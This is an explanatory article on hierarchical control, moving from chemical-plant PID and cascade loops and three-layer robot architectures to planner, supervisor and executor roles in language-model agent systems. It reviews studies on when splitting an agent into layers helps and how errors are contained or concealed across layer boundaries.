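# Planning, supervision and direct control in layered AI agents: how the work is divided and how it fails

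## What the layers are and where the design comes from

Layered control divides decision-making in an autonomous machine or program among parts that run at different speeds. The slower parts usually direct the faster ones. Chemical plants and many mobile robots use this design. More recently, developers have applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or physical equipment.

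Three roles recur in these systems. The *planning layer* chooses goals and the order of steps. It uses coarse information, such as a map or a list of orders, and it plans furthest ahead and acts least often. The *supervisory layer* turns the plan into targets for the layer below, monitors progress, and changes the targets or the mode of operation when progress falls short. The *direct-control layer* moves the actuators (valves, motors, heaters) or, in pure software, executes single actions such as one database query. It uses raw measurements and has the shortest cycle. Process engineers call it the regulatory layer.

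The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the arrangement an exact form in its section on hierarchical control. Each layer treats everything below it as a "virtual body", which accepts commands and returns percepts, meaning reports about the world. Write S for what a layer remembers, P_low for the percepts from below and C_high for the commands from above. The layer then consists of three functions of the same inputs:

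- remember: S × P_low × C_high → S
- command: S × P_low × C_high → C_low
- tell: S × P_low × C_high → P_high

The *command* function produces the orders for the layer below, and *tell* produces the percepts for the layer above. An upper layer without its own sensors can learn only what *tell* passes up about the world. The textbook lists simplification as an advantage of the design, since lower layers react quickly and hide details that the upper layers do not need.

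### Feedback, setpoints and a cooled reactor

The running example is an invented chemical reactor in which a reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away. A controller holds the contents at 80 °C by adjusting the coolant valve, which is normally 40% open.

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2016) sets out the standard vocabulary. The temperature is the *controlled variable*, the measured quantity that the controller is meant to hold at a target. That target, 80 °C, is the *setpoint*. The valve opening is the *manipulated variable*, the quantity that the controller changes to reach the target. A change in the temperature of the cooling water is a *disturbance* because it affects the reactor and the controller cannot control it.

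Suppose the cooling water arrives warmer than usual. It removes less heat, and the reactor rises above 80 °C. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, opens the valve beyond 40%, and keeps adjusting it until the temperature returns to the setpoint about ten minutes later. This is *feedback*, which corrects the error without information about its cause. With *feedforward*, the controller would measure the incoming water and open the valve further before the reactor warmed, which requires a model of how the water affects the reactor. AIChE compares pure feedback to driving by the rear-view mirror, but feedback usually tolerates errors in the model and the measurements much better than feedforward does.

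Most controllers of this kind are PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative); AIChE puts the number of PID loops in the world at about five billion. If e is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, the valve opening is

u = u₀ + K · [ e + (1/τ_I) ∫ e dt + τ_D · de/dt ]

where u₀ is the normal opening and K, τ_I and τ_D are constants that an engineer tunes. The integral term deserves a moment. Suppose the warm water calls for a valve at 50%, and the controller has only the proportional term, with K at 5% of opening per degree. The extra 10% can then come only from a lasting error of 2 °C, and the reactor stays at 82 °C for good. The integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the temperature returns to exactly 80 °C and the valve stays wherever it has to be. That holds until *saturation*: once the valve is fully open, further commands have no effect.

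Two slower layers sit above this loop.

| Layer | What it decides | What it receives | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which batches to make, and in what order | Orders, stocks, reports on finished batches | Daily |
| Supervisory | The temperature setpoint | Temperature record, product quality | Hourly |
| Direct control | The opening of the coolant valve | Current temperature | Continuously; settles in 10 minutes |

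The supervisor revises the setpoint once an hour, which is six times as long as the loop takes to settle. The loop has therefore finished responding to one revision long before the next, and the supervisor can plan as if the temperature changed as soon as the setpoint did. Control engineers call this *time-scale separation*. An independent trip, a simple safety device separate from all three layers, shuts the reaction down at 95 °C, which is below the 110 °C the vessel can withstand.

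### The process plant: from one operator per valve to a hierarchy

Automatic control of chemical processes began around 1920, when large continuous plants for ammonia and oil products appeared. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes that these plants started with one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. Simple on-off controllers made the process oscillate. Proportional controllers ran smoothly but left the lasting error described above, which operators had to correct by hand until manufacturers added "automatic reset", later called the integral term. By the 1930s engineers were also using cascade control, a two-layer hierarchy in which the output of one controller is the setpoint of another.

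The modern plant extends the same link upwards. Regulatory control works over seconds to minutes and keeps the plant from drifting. Supervisory control, over minutes to hours, follows the targets from above, switches between them as operating limits come into play, and looks after the regulatory layer, for instance by keeping its valves away from saturation. Real-time optimisation, over hours to days, searches for the cheapest operating point. In Skogestad's formulation it minimises

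J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q

that is, the cost of the feed minus the value of the products plus the cost of energy. Scheduling sits on top and decides over days or weeks what the plant will make. Each layer adjusts the setpoints of the layer beneath it, and only at the bottom do the adjustments reach valves. The layers can even use different models of the same plant: typically a detailed steady-state model for optimisation, a linear dynamic one for supervision, and almost none for the PID loops.

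In *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, Skogestad (2011) says that a single large controller that sets every valve directly is easy enough to formulate, and that modern computers might even solve the problem. He still expects that no normal-sized plant will ever use one, because simple controllers that each handle a few variables give acceptable results with far less modelling and tuning. This is an engineer's judgement about effort and has not been proved.

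Real plants also don't always match the hierarchy. Most have no optimisation layer, Skogestad notes, so people do that work by hand or build it into the control layers, and the supervisory and regulatory layers often run in the same computer system. AIChE counts the tiers differently, with sensors and valves as a tier of their own. The layers are best understood as roles. In the three-role vocabulary, scheduling is planning, while real-time optimisation falls between planning and supervision because it chooses targets but not the order of steps.

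### Robots: sense-plan-act, subsumption and three layers

Robotics reached a similar structure after more disagreement. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three stages. A sensing system turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a chapter written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Gat explains why this *sense-plan-act* design disappointed. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime and invalidate the plan. And when a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot still executed the remaining steps, in a situation they weren't intended for. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because someone has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

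Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the problem by behaviour instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders without hitting things, level 2 explores, level 3 builds maps and plans routes, and the levels continue up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave. The builder completes and debugs level 0 and never alters it again. Level 1 can then read data inside level 0 and replace some of the signals there with its own. Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture*. Level 0 keeps running with no information about the layer above, so if an upper layer produces nothing in time, the robot still behaves sensibly at a lower level of competence. The modules are small state machines that exchange messages without acknowledgement, and Brooks reports that messages are lost quite often.

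A subsuming layer overwrites a signal inside the lower layer, whereas a plant supervisor gives the lower layer a setpoint. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the subsuming architecture and found that they could not design the upper layers independently, because those layers depended on the inner workings of the lower ones. Small changes to the lower layers forced a redesign of the whole system. They also found cases in which a lower layer should override a higher one.

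Gat's evidence on performance supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot, fetched soda cans from offices, but Gat found no record of it completing a single flawless run. Tooth and Rocky III, whose upper layers advised the lower layers instead of overriding them, completed many dozens of trials without failing. Gat concedes that their tasks were easier, and Gat had also worked on both robots. Their main drawback was that giving them a new task required rewriting the program.

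Around 1990 at least three groups, Gat's among them, arrived at nearly the same design. A *controller* runs fast feedback loops such as wall-following. A *deliberator* does slow computation, mostly planning. A *sequencer* between them chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run at the moment, supplies its parameters, and responds when the outcome is not the intended one. The three layers correspond to direct control, planning and supervision, respectively.

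Sense-plan-act had no sequencer. Elsaesser and Slack (1994), in *Integrating Delibrative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, explain why one is needed using the example of walking to a door. "Put one foot in front of the other until at door 5" is a trivial instruction, but a classical planner must prove that a definite chain of states leads to the goal, and here the number of states is indefinite. Their sequencer holds a library of ready-made routines with loops and conditions, so the planner can treat "open the door" as one step. The sequencing software was too slow to keep a robot safe, so it only configured the fast layer beneath it. All three layers had to run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The paper gives a rationale for this design but no results, because Elsaesser and Slack had not yet tested the full combination.

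Gat assigns algorithms to layers by the kind of internal state they keep. Algorithms with no stored state go in the controller, those that store information about the past go in the sequencer, and those that predict the future go in the deliberator. Because stored state can drift out of step with the world, Gat lets the controller keep only filters and short-lived memories that expire after a fixed time, and forbids lengthy searches in the sequencer. No algorithm on a real robot always succeeds, so a controller should also "fail cognizantly", meaning that it should detect its own failures so the layers above can respond.

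Gat derived these rules from experience and made exceptions when necessary. Under the rules, a robot called Alfred should have handled its response to collisions in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions by the current in its motors, and by then stress had built up in the drive, so it had to back away immediately. Gat therefore put the response in the controller. In ATLANTIS, Gat's own architecture, the sequencer calls on the planner as needed, so the slowest layer is not always in command.

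The criterion also works poorly across fields. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model to optimise a short sequence of future actions and applies only the first. Because MPC predicts, Gat's rule would place it in the deliberator, but process engineers put it in the supervisory layer. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts it in the bottom layer of a robot, beneath a learned policy. Gat resolves most of the contradiction by remarking that "fast" and "slow" are relative to the environment, and that a planner that was quick enough could sit in the controller. A planner that takes seconds is fast for a reactor but slow for a walking robot.

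### The same roles in language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents have deliberately adopted these ideas. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes a control program for a four-legged robot, modelled on the three-layer design. One language-model loop acts as the deliberator, breaking a task into subtasks and reconsidering them every two seconds. Another acts as the sequencer, turning the current subtask into a stream of calls to ready-made skills. Chen and colleagues added a scheduler above these loops to arbitrate between competing tasks, and a layer of reflexes below them. A language model translates a rule such as "step back if anything comes within 0.2 m" into ordinary code beforehand, and the robot then evaluates the code at high frequency without calling the model. Chen and colleagues present the independent timing of the layers as an advance on the classical template,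 though Elsaesser and Slack had insisted on it in 1994. The use of language models in the upper layers is more novel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, any planning layer may be wrong and the rest of the system has to contain its bad outputs.

The language model usually sits in an upper layer because it is too slow for fast control. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, sorts designs by time scale and marks the millisecond range as infeasible. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a proposal for factories, likewise keeps the model on a slow planning cycle wherever control decisions must be made within a second. It leaves the bottom layer to classical controllers and, where necessary, a certified safety computer. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), on recovery from plant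 faults, the model supervises and proposes corrective actions but does not replace regulatory control. Robots use learned models further down. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns images and instructions into movement, sits between the planner and the motors. One navigation system that Qin and colleagues describe runs a planner at 2 cycles a second and a learned policy at 30, with MPC beneath.

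In agents that act only on software, the match is looser. Usually an *orchestrator*, a language-model agent, divides a task among *subagents*, which each carry out a part and report back. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, is typical. Its supervisor agent writes a short plan, delegates each step to a worker agent with its own context, checks the result, and replans if the step has failed. The supervisor agent therefore does both the planning and the supervision.

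Some researchers apply the whole control vocabulary to agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews work that gives each feedback loop its own agent, with a setpoint, a controlled variable and an order of priority for conflicts. This is natural when there is a physical process to measure. However, a subagent that summarises documents has no measured quantity that moves towards a target as it works, and nothing guarantees that its second attempt will be closer than its first. Time-scale separation is often missing too. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents in a chain generally run one after another, so the time for a request grows with the number of agents, whereas the control layers of a plant all run at once.

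Another difference is that the reactor's temperature loop runs continuously, while a subagent or a robot skill finishes. It needs a *termination condition*, a rule for when the lower layer hands control back. In a software agent, the subagent often applies that rule to itself and then writes its own report of what it did. A thermometer reading can also be wrong, but it comes from a sensor rather than from the temperature controller.

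### Errors that a boundary contains and errors that it conceals

Every boundary between layers raises two separate questions: which errors it *contains*, so that their effects stop there, and which it *conceals*, so that no sign of them reaches the person or part of the system that could act on them.

More than one of these answers can apply to a single event. Suppose deposits slowly foul the reactor's cooling surfaces. The integral term opens the valve a little further each week and the temperature stays at 80 °C, so the loop has contained the fault. But the hourly supervisor receives only temperature and product quality, which are both normal. It doesn't receive the valve position, which is the only sign of the fault.

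The delivery robot in the textbook on computational agents shows the same thing in a few lines of code. Its top layer sends the middle layer one location at a time, with a limit of 200 steps. If an obstacle blocks the way, the middle layer stops at the limit and reports that the robot has not arrived. The limit keeps the robot from circling forever, but the textbook's program discards the report, so the top layer moves on to the next location whether or not the robot arrived.

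Alfred's wall-following routine handled this better. Sonar sometimes glanced off a wall, which made the wall seem suddenly far away. The routine rejected such readings and steered by the last good heading, so a brief fault didn't interrupt the robot. If the bad readings continued for two metres, the robot stopped, which exposed the fault.

Errors also pass from higher layers to lower ones, and a lower layer that works well does not stop them. If the reactor's supervisor mistakenly sends a setpoint of 97 °C, the temperature loop will drive the temperature towards 97 °C just as reliably as it held 80 °C. The trip limits the harm by shutting the reactor down at 95 °C, 15 degrees below the vessel's limit. It would do the same if the valve had jammed or the cooling water had failed, so operators cannot tell from the shutdown alone whether the setpoint was wrong or the equipment had failed.

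## Deciding whether to split an agent into layers

A boundary between layers can hide errors as well as contain them, so a designer needs a good reason to add one. Four reasons are common. Each part can work from a shorter context (the text that a language model reads before it acts), with less irrelevant material. The parts can run at different speeds, as the reactor's hourly supervisor and its temperature loop do. Engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. And the boundary is a natural place to check work before it goes further.

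The advantage of a single agent, or a single central controller, is that it has all the information at once. It needs no coordination, and no summary can drop a detail that a later step needs. Skogestad's objection to one large plant controller is the effort of modelling and tuning it. That matters less for language-model agents, because the same model can fill every role with little more than a change of instructions. Whether to split them into layers depends mostly on what information is lost in handoffs and which errors the checks catch.

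### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

The argument for one agent has an exact form, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, H everything an agent has read, and M a summary based on H alone. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A second agent that receives only M can never be better informed than an agent that has H. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the two designs on questions that require several linked facts, with an equal budget of thinking tokens (words or parts of words). Single agents matched or beat five multi-agent designs across three families of models, unless their use of the context had deteriorated far enough.

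That exception matters because the inequality counts the information an agent has, not the information it uses, and language models often make more mistakes as the context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this cost against the cost of handoffs. In their model a task is a chain of L steps, and each step adds k tokens to the context. A step that fails with probability ε has a loss of −log(1 − ε), so that losses add up along the chain. The loss rises by λ for every token in the context. Each handoff to a fresh agent adds a loss of h and a summary of s tokens. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, the chain of agents beats the single agent when

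L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

The example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side comes to 21.5, so a single agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions. On longer ledgers, handing off after every transaction does better than using a single agent, and handing off after every four or five does better still, since the best interval on a long task is about √(2h/λk), or 4.5. If context length made no difference, λ would be zero and the single agent would do better at any ledger length.

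Those values are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured both values for one small open model on generated ledgers. These measurements imply a crossover at 10 transactions. A chain of agents handling five transactions each beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. Anchan and Sen didn't test ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions, so they did not observe the single agent winning.

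How much a long context hurts also depends on what counts as a failure. In another test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of filler before arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic error rate hardly changed, from 5.5% without filler to 6.0% with the most. But with the most filler, the model omitted the required answer line in 51 of 200 responses, even though the number was right in 47 of them. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, and doing so would take far fewer resources than adding an agent.

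The quality of the split also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a split designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with long price tables. Frameworks that automatically divided the same task gained at most 6.6 points. The expert design barely helped the older GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen's explanation is that a split cannot help a model that already fails with a short context.

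### What 260 configurations found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. Its current version covers 260 configurations, with up to nine models on six benchmarks, each under five architectures. One architecture is a single agent. The other four use several agents, which either work independently and have their outputs joined by a program, debate as peers, work under an orchestrator, or combine an orchestrator with peer discussion (the hybrid). Every configuration had the same tools and prompts.

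Kim and colleagues also state that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but their figures fit this poorly. Systems with an orchestrator succeeded about as often as single agents overall, yet achieved less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. If the token totals were not closely matched, the difference favoured the teams, so it does not explain their losses.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Range over all four team designs |
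|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so the −70.0% for independent agents on sequential planning is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

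The planning benchmark consists of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material to the crafting grid and crafted the item. An orchestrated team used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while others covered the news and the effects on operations, and none had to wait for another's result.

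Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression in which the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The evidence is weaker than they suggest when they call this their most robust result. Because they had only six benchmarks, they repeated the significance tests in a form that allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, on which the threshold depends, was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The score itself remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004), but this mainly means that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent does well.

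The averages in the table don't fit a 45% threshold neatly either. Peer debate helped slightly on office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and an orchestrator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where they scored 34.4%. Better support for the threshold comes from three newer models that Kim and colleagues ran only on the web-browsing benchmark. The best team design raised the strongest model's score from 45% to 48%, and the other two models' scores from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. A designer can reasonably treat 45% as a reason to question the need for more agents, but not as a cut-off.

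The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full version correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations on the same benchmarks. But for the three newer models, it predicted the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best. Someone choosing an architecture for a new task would learn more from running a single agent and one team design on a sample of that task than from the regression.

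### Error amplification and the value of a check

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These are *trace-level* estimates, based on the tokens in the execution logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), citing an earlier version of the work, describes them as multiples of the failure rate, but single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no system could fail more than 1.87 times as often. The *task-level* factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and can be calculated directly from the overall success rates.

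| Architecture | Success rate | Average turns | Trace-level factor | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply. The factor varies much more across individual benchmarks. Independent agents failed 1.92 times as often as a single agent on sequential planning, while an orchestrated team failed 0.57 times as often on financial analysis. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on success in a regression that included the other measures (p = 0.658). So the fall from 17.2 to 4.4 does not mean that an orchestrator prevents three-quarters of failures.

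Banu gives a simple model of what an orchestrator's check is worth. A job has n parts, each done by a different worker. Each worker makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and one surviving error ruins the job. The orchestrator catches and repairs a share d of the errors. The job then fails with probability

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ

With three workers and p = 0.1, the job fails 27.1% of the time without a check. If the orchestrator catches and repairs half the errors, the failure rate falls to 14.3%, or to 15.6% if each repair is wrong as often as the original work.

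A single agent that did all three parts of the job, with the same chance of error in each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. Banu concludes that the team amplifies errors 2.71 times by comparing the 27.1% with the 10% failure rate of one worker, which does only one part. In this model the gain comes entirely from the check, which a designer could add to a single agent, so a separate layer helps only if it makes the check better. Anchan and Sen suggest that it might, because a checker with a fresh context may be less likely to repeat the original mistake, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

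The model also assumes that whatever misled the worker does not mislead the checker. If the reactor's thermometer reads 5 °C low, a supervisor that checks the temperature loop with the same thermometer will find nothing wrong. Language-model agents have the same problem when worker and checker run on the same model and both misread an instruction. Anchan and Sen represent this by reducing the catch rate from q to q(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that worker and checker share the cause of the error. With q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the orchestrator catches only 20% of errors and the three-part job fails 22.1% of the time. With ρ = 1, it catches none and the failure rate returns to 27.1%.

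When workers share errors, a three-part job fails less often, but checks that compare their answers become less reliable. If all three workers either err together or not at all, the job fails only 10% of the time even without a check, because the errors fall on the same jobs. When three workers instead answer the same question and the majority decides, independent errors produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. If all three share one worker's result, right or wrong, on half the questions, the rate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%, and adding workers can't bring it below 5%.

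### Replacing the planner, then the executor

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, tested whether one layer can be replaced without replacing the other. In their simulated defender, a planner chooses which part of a computer network to protect every five steps. At every step, an executor can place a decoy in that part, isolate a machine there or do nothing. In the baseline, both layers are controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to earn a reward. Each network size has its own trained pair. The researchers replaced first the planner and then both layers with a language model that had no training for the task.

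The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model. Compromise is the share of steps in which the attacker moved to another machine, and impact is the share in which it disrupted its target.

| Network | Both layers trained: compromise, impact | Language-model planner only | Language model in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 machines | 5.32%, 1.22% | 7.15%, 16.45% | 1.15%, 0.10% |
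| 100 machines | 14.88%, 5.10% | 11.95%, 3.20% | 1.40%, 0.05% |
| 1,010 machines | 17.95%, 15.20% | 11.75%, 9.25% | 1.00%, 0.00% |

Replacing only the planner helped moderately on the two larger networks but raised impact more than thirteenfold on the smallest. The trained executor may have adapted to its original planner, although Doppalapudi and colleagues did not examine this. On the largest network, language models with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters produced identical results as planners, which suggests that the executor was the limiting factor. Replacing the executor as well nearly eliminated the attacks, but only with a capable model. On the largest network, impact was still 14.10% with a 3-billion-parameter model in both layers and 11.60% with a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in security.

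The web-browsing results of Kim and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. When they paired a strong and a weak model from the same family under an orchestrator, the pair did better with the strong model as subagent. This held in all three families, but the difference was only 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks.

Several gaps limit what a designer can conclude from the cyber-defence experiment. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not combine the trained planner with a language-model executor, so they cannot separate the effect of a better executor from that of two layers that suit each other. They also did not test a single-layer defender, so they have no evidence that the hierarchy itself helped. Each result covers 20 episodes from one random seed against a scripted attacker. The reward penalises isolating healthy machines, but the published results omit both the reward and the number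 of machines isolated. An executor that cut off much of the network would score well on compromise and impact, and the results would not show that it had done so.

### Task features for and against splitting

The clearest reason to split an agent is that the task has independent parts. Banu gives the example of a supplier assessment with legal, security and cost reviews that take eight minutes each. One agent needs 24 minutes. Three agents working in parallel need ten, including two minutes for a coordinator, which is 2.4 times as fast. If the legal review depends on what the security review finds, the legal agent must either wait for the findings or guess them.

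When steps must run in strict sequence, that is a reason not to split them among agents. Banu's example is a bug fix in three steps of 100 tokens each. Dividing it among three agents adds two handoffs, each using 25 tokens to write the message and 20 to reconstruct missing context, so the total rises from 300 tokens to 390. The extra tokens are justified only if one of the agents has information or abilities that the others lack. Splitting a very long sequence can still be justified, as in the ledger experiment, if the model's performance declines as its context grows and a short note can include everything the next agent needs.

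A large set of tools is probably another reason not to split, but the evidence is mixed. If three agents share 18 tools equally, each holds six and has to find out which agent holds any of the other twelve it needs. Kim and colleagues found that inefficient coordination hurt performance more on tasks with many tools, but this result was also no longer statistically significant after they accounted for similarities within benchmarks (p rose from 0.002 to 0.205). Peer debate still improved performance by 5.6% on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16). Banu points out that a shared directory of which agent holds which tool removes much of the searching.

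A separate checking layer is more useful when it has access to independent evidence. A test suite or a second thermometer can expose an error that the worker and a checker built on the same model would both miss.

In physical systems, speed can be reason enough to split the agent, regardless of these features, because a language model is too slow to run the fastest control loops. None of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks includes a physical process, so their results don't count against a separate direct-control layer in such systems.

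## Assigning control tasks by time scale in a process plant

A process plant always needs a fast bottom layer, because something has to adjust the valves every few seconds. The designer must decide which variables each layer controls and how much slower each layer must be than the one below it. Skogestad proposes a seven-step procedure in which the first four steps work down from the plant's economics and the last three work up from its valves.

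1. Define the cost to minimise and the constraints.
2. Find the degrees of freedom and optimise them for the expected disturbances.
3. Choose the variables to control for economic reasons.
4. Decide where to set the production rate.
5. Design the regulatory layer.
6. Design the supervisory layer.
7. Decide whether the plant needs real-time optimisation.

The engineer then tests the result in a dynamic simulation where possible. In an article for Control Global (2011), Skogestad called the underlying mathematical problem "almost hopeless" and expected to have a final procedure by about 2025. Course slides from 2025 list the same seven steps. These steps are engineering rules and do not guarantee the best possible structure.

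### Choosing what to control

The cost is usually the one given earlier, feed plus energy minus the value of the products. The degrees of freedom are whatever the operators can still choose. To find how many there are, an engineer counts the valves and other inputs, leaving out those with no lasting effect on the process, such as a valve that only changes the level in a buffer tank. Optimising the rest for each expected disturbance is usually the slowest step, but the engineer does it offline. Its main result is a list of *active constraints*, the limits at which the plant should operate to minimise the cost.

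Skogestad's *Plantwide process control* gives the example of a driver who wants to arrive as early as possible on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. The best speed is the limit, so the driver only needs to set cruise control to 50 km/h. Similarly, if a column separates methanol from water and the methanol may contain at most 1% water, it is best to run at that limit. Purer methanol would take more energy and give the buyer methanol in place of water they would have accepted. The cheap by-product is water that may contain at most 5% methanol. Here the best purity is often higher than the limit requires, because recovering more of the methanol may be worth the energy.

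Suppose the reactor is most profitable when it runs hot, but its product degrades above 87 °C. That limit is active, but the setpoint has to be lower because the thermometer may read 0.5 °C low and the temperature may stray 1.5 °C from the setpoint before the loop corrects it. The supervisor therefore leaves a margin of 2 °C, called the *back-off*, and sends a setpoint of 85 °C. If better tuning kept the temperature within 0.5 °C of the setpoint, the supervisor could send 86 °C. If only the average temperature mattered, the back-off would have to cover only the thermometer's error, because integral action removes any lasting deviation.

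For the degrees of freedom that remain once the active constraints are controlled, Skogestad looks for a *self-optimising variable*, one that keeps the process close to its optimum despite disturbances when it is held at a constant setpoint. *Decomposition and optimal operation*, a set of slides on the procedure, illustrates this with two runners. A sprinter should run at maximum power, which is an active constraint. A marathon runner's best power is below the maximum and changes with the hills, so the runner needs something else to hold constant. Heart rate works well, since a runner who keeps it constant slows down on a climb without calculating anything. Speed works badly because it fixes the finishing time, which is the cost being minimised. A runner cannot sustain a speed setpoint that is too high and loses time unnecessarily with one that is too low. The general rule is never to control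 the cost, or any variable that is at its maximum or minimum at the optimum.

A combination of measurements can do better than a single one. In the slides' example, each degree of slope raises the runner's best heart rate h by 0.25 beats per minute and lowers the best speed v by 0.2 metres per second. The combination

c = h + 1.25v

then has the same best value on every slope, because 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0. Holding c constant lets the heart rate rise as the runner slows. The ideal variable would be the slope of the cost curve, dJ/du, which is zero at an unconstrained optimum, but a plant can rarely measure it.

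### Production rate, regulation and supervision

One flow in the plant usually sets the production rate. The location of that flow makes no difference in steady state, but it determines how the engineer must control every tank level. The engineer should use the outflow to control the level in tanks downstream of that flow, and the inflow in tanks upstream of it. Skogestad calls this the radiation rule because the control of levels radiates outwards from the fixed flow. When the plant runs at full capacity, it is best to set the rate close to the bottleneck, where any margin kept below the maximum flow is lost production.

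The regulatory layer should control variables that drift quickly, typically levels, pressures and some temperatures, using valves that have a large, fast and direct effect on them. This layer doesn't use up any degrees of freedom, because the supervisor can adjust a setpoint in place of each valve it could have adjusted before. Skogestad advises keeping the layer independent of prices and market conditions, so that the basic loops stay the same when the economics change. The exception is a hard limit that needs tight control, which belongs in the regulatory layer even if the reason for it is economic.

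The supervisory layer can often switch between active constraints without an optimiser. Suppose the reactor's feed valve normally holds the production rate, but the pressure has an upper limit. One controller calculates the valve opening for the desired rate, another calculates the opening that would bring the pressure to its limit, and a *selector* sends the smaller of the two to the valve. The production controller sets the valve until the pressure reaches the limit, and then the pressure controller takes over. If selectors in series could conflict, the one for the most important constraint goes last.

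Step 7 often ends with the decision to leave the optimiser out, because instruments can detect most constraints directly. If the highest permitted reactor temperature is also the most profitable, a simple controller that holds the reactor at that temperature can replace a detailed model of its energy balance. de Prada (2021), in *Control Hierarchy of Large Processing Plants*, calls the hierarchy the "automation pyramid" and describes all of its layers as necessary for optimal operation. Someone or something must still choose the economic setpoints, and the disagreement is partly about where that happens. Skogestad's approach makes much of that choice at the design stage, which works as long as the best setpoints change little afterwards.

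### Cascade control and the ratio between layers

Cascade control, in which one controller supplies another's setpoint, is the simplest two-layer arrangement. Suppose an engineer adds a flow meter to the reactor's cooling water. The temperature controller now sends a flow setpoint to a flow controller, which moves the valve. If the water pressure drops, the flow controller restores the flow within seconds, before the reactor warms noticeably.

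The inner loop also hides the valve's irregularities. Let L be the loop gain, the controller's gain multiplied by the valve's effect on the flow. With proportional control alone, the flow w settles at

w = w_s · L / (1 + L)

where w_s is its setpoint. If L is 20, the flow reaches 95% of the setpoint. If wear halves the valve's effect, L falls to 10 and the flow still reaches 91%. Integral action closes the remaining gap in both cases. The temperature controller therefore doesn't need a model of the valve, although a change in the valve does alter how fast the flow responds. In one of Skogestad's examples, a 50% increase in the effect of the manipulated variable shortens the inner loop's time constant from 4 seconds to 2.7. The *time constant* is the time a loop needs to complete 63% of its response to a new setpoint.

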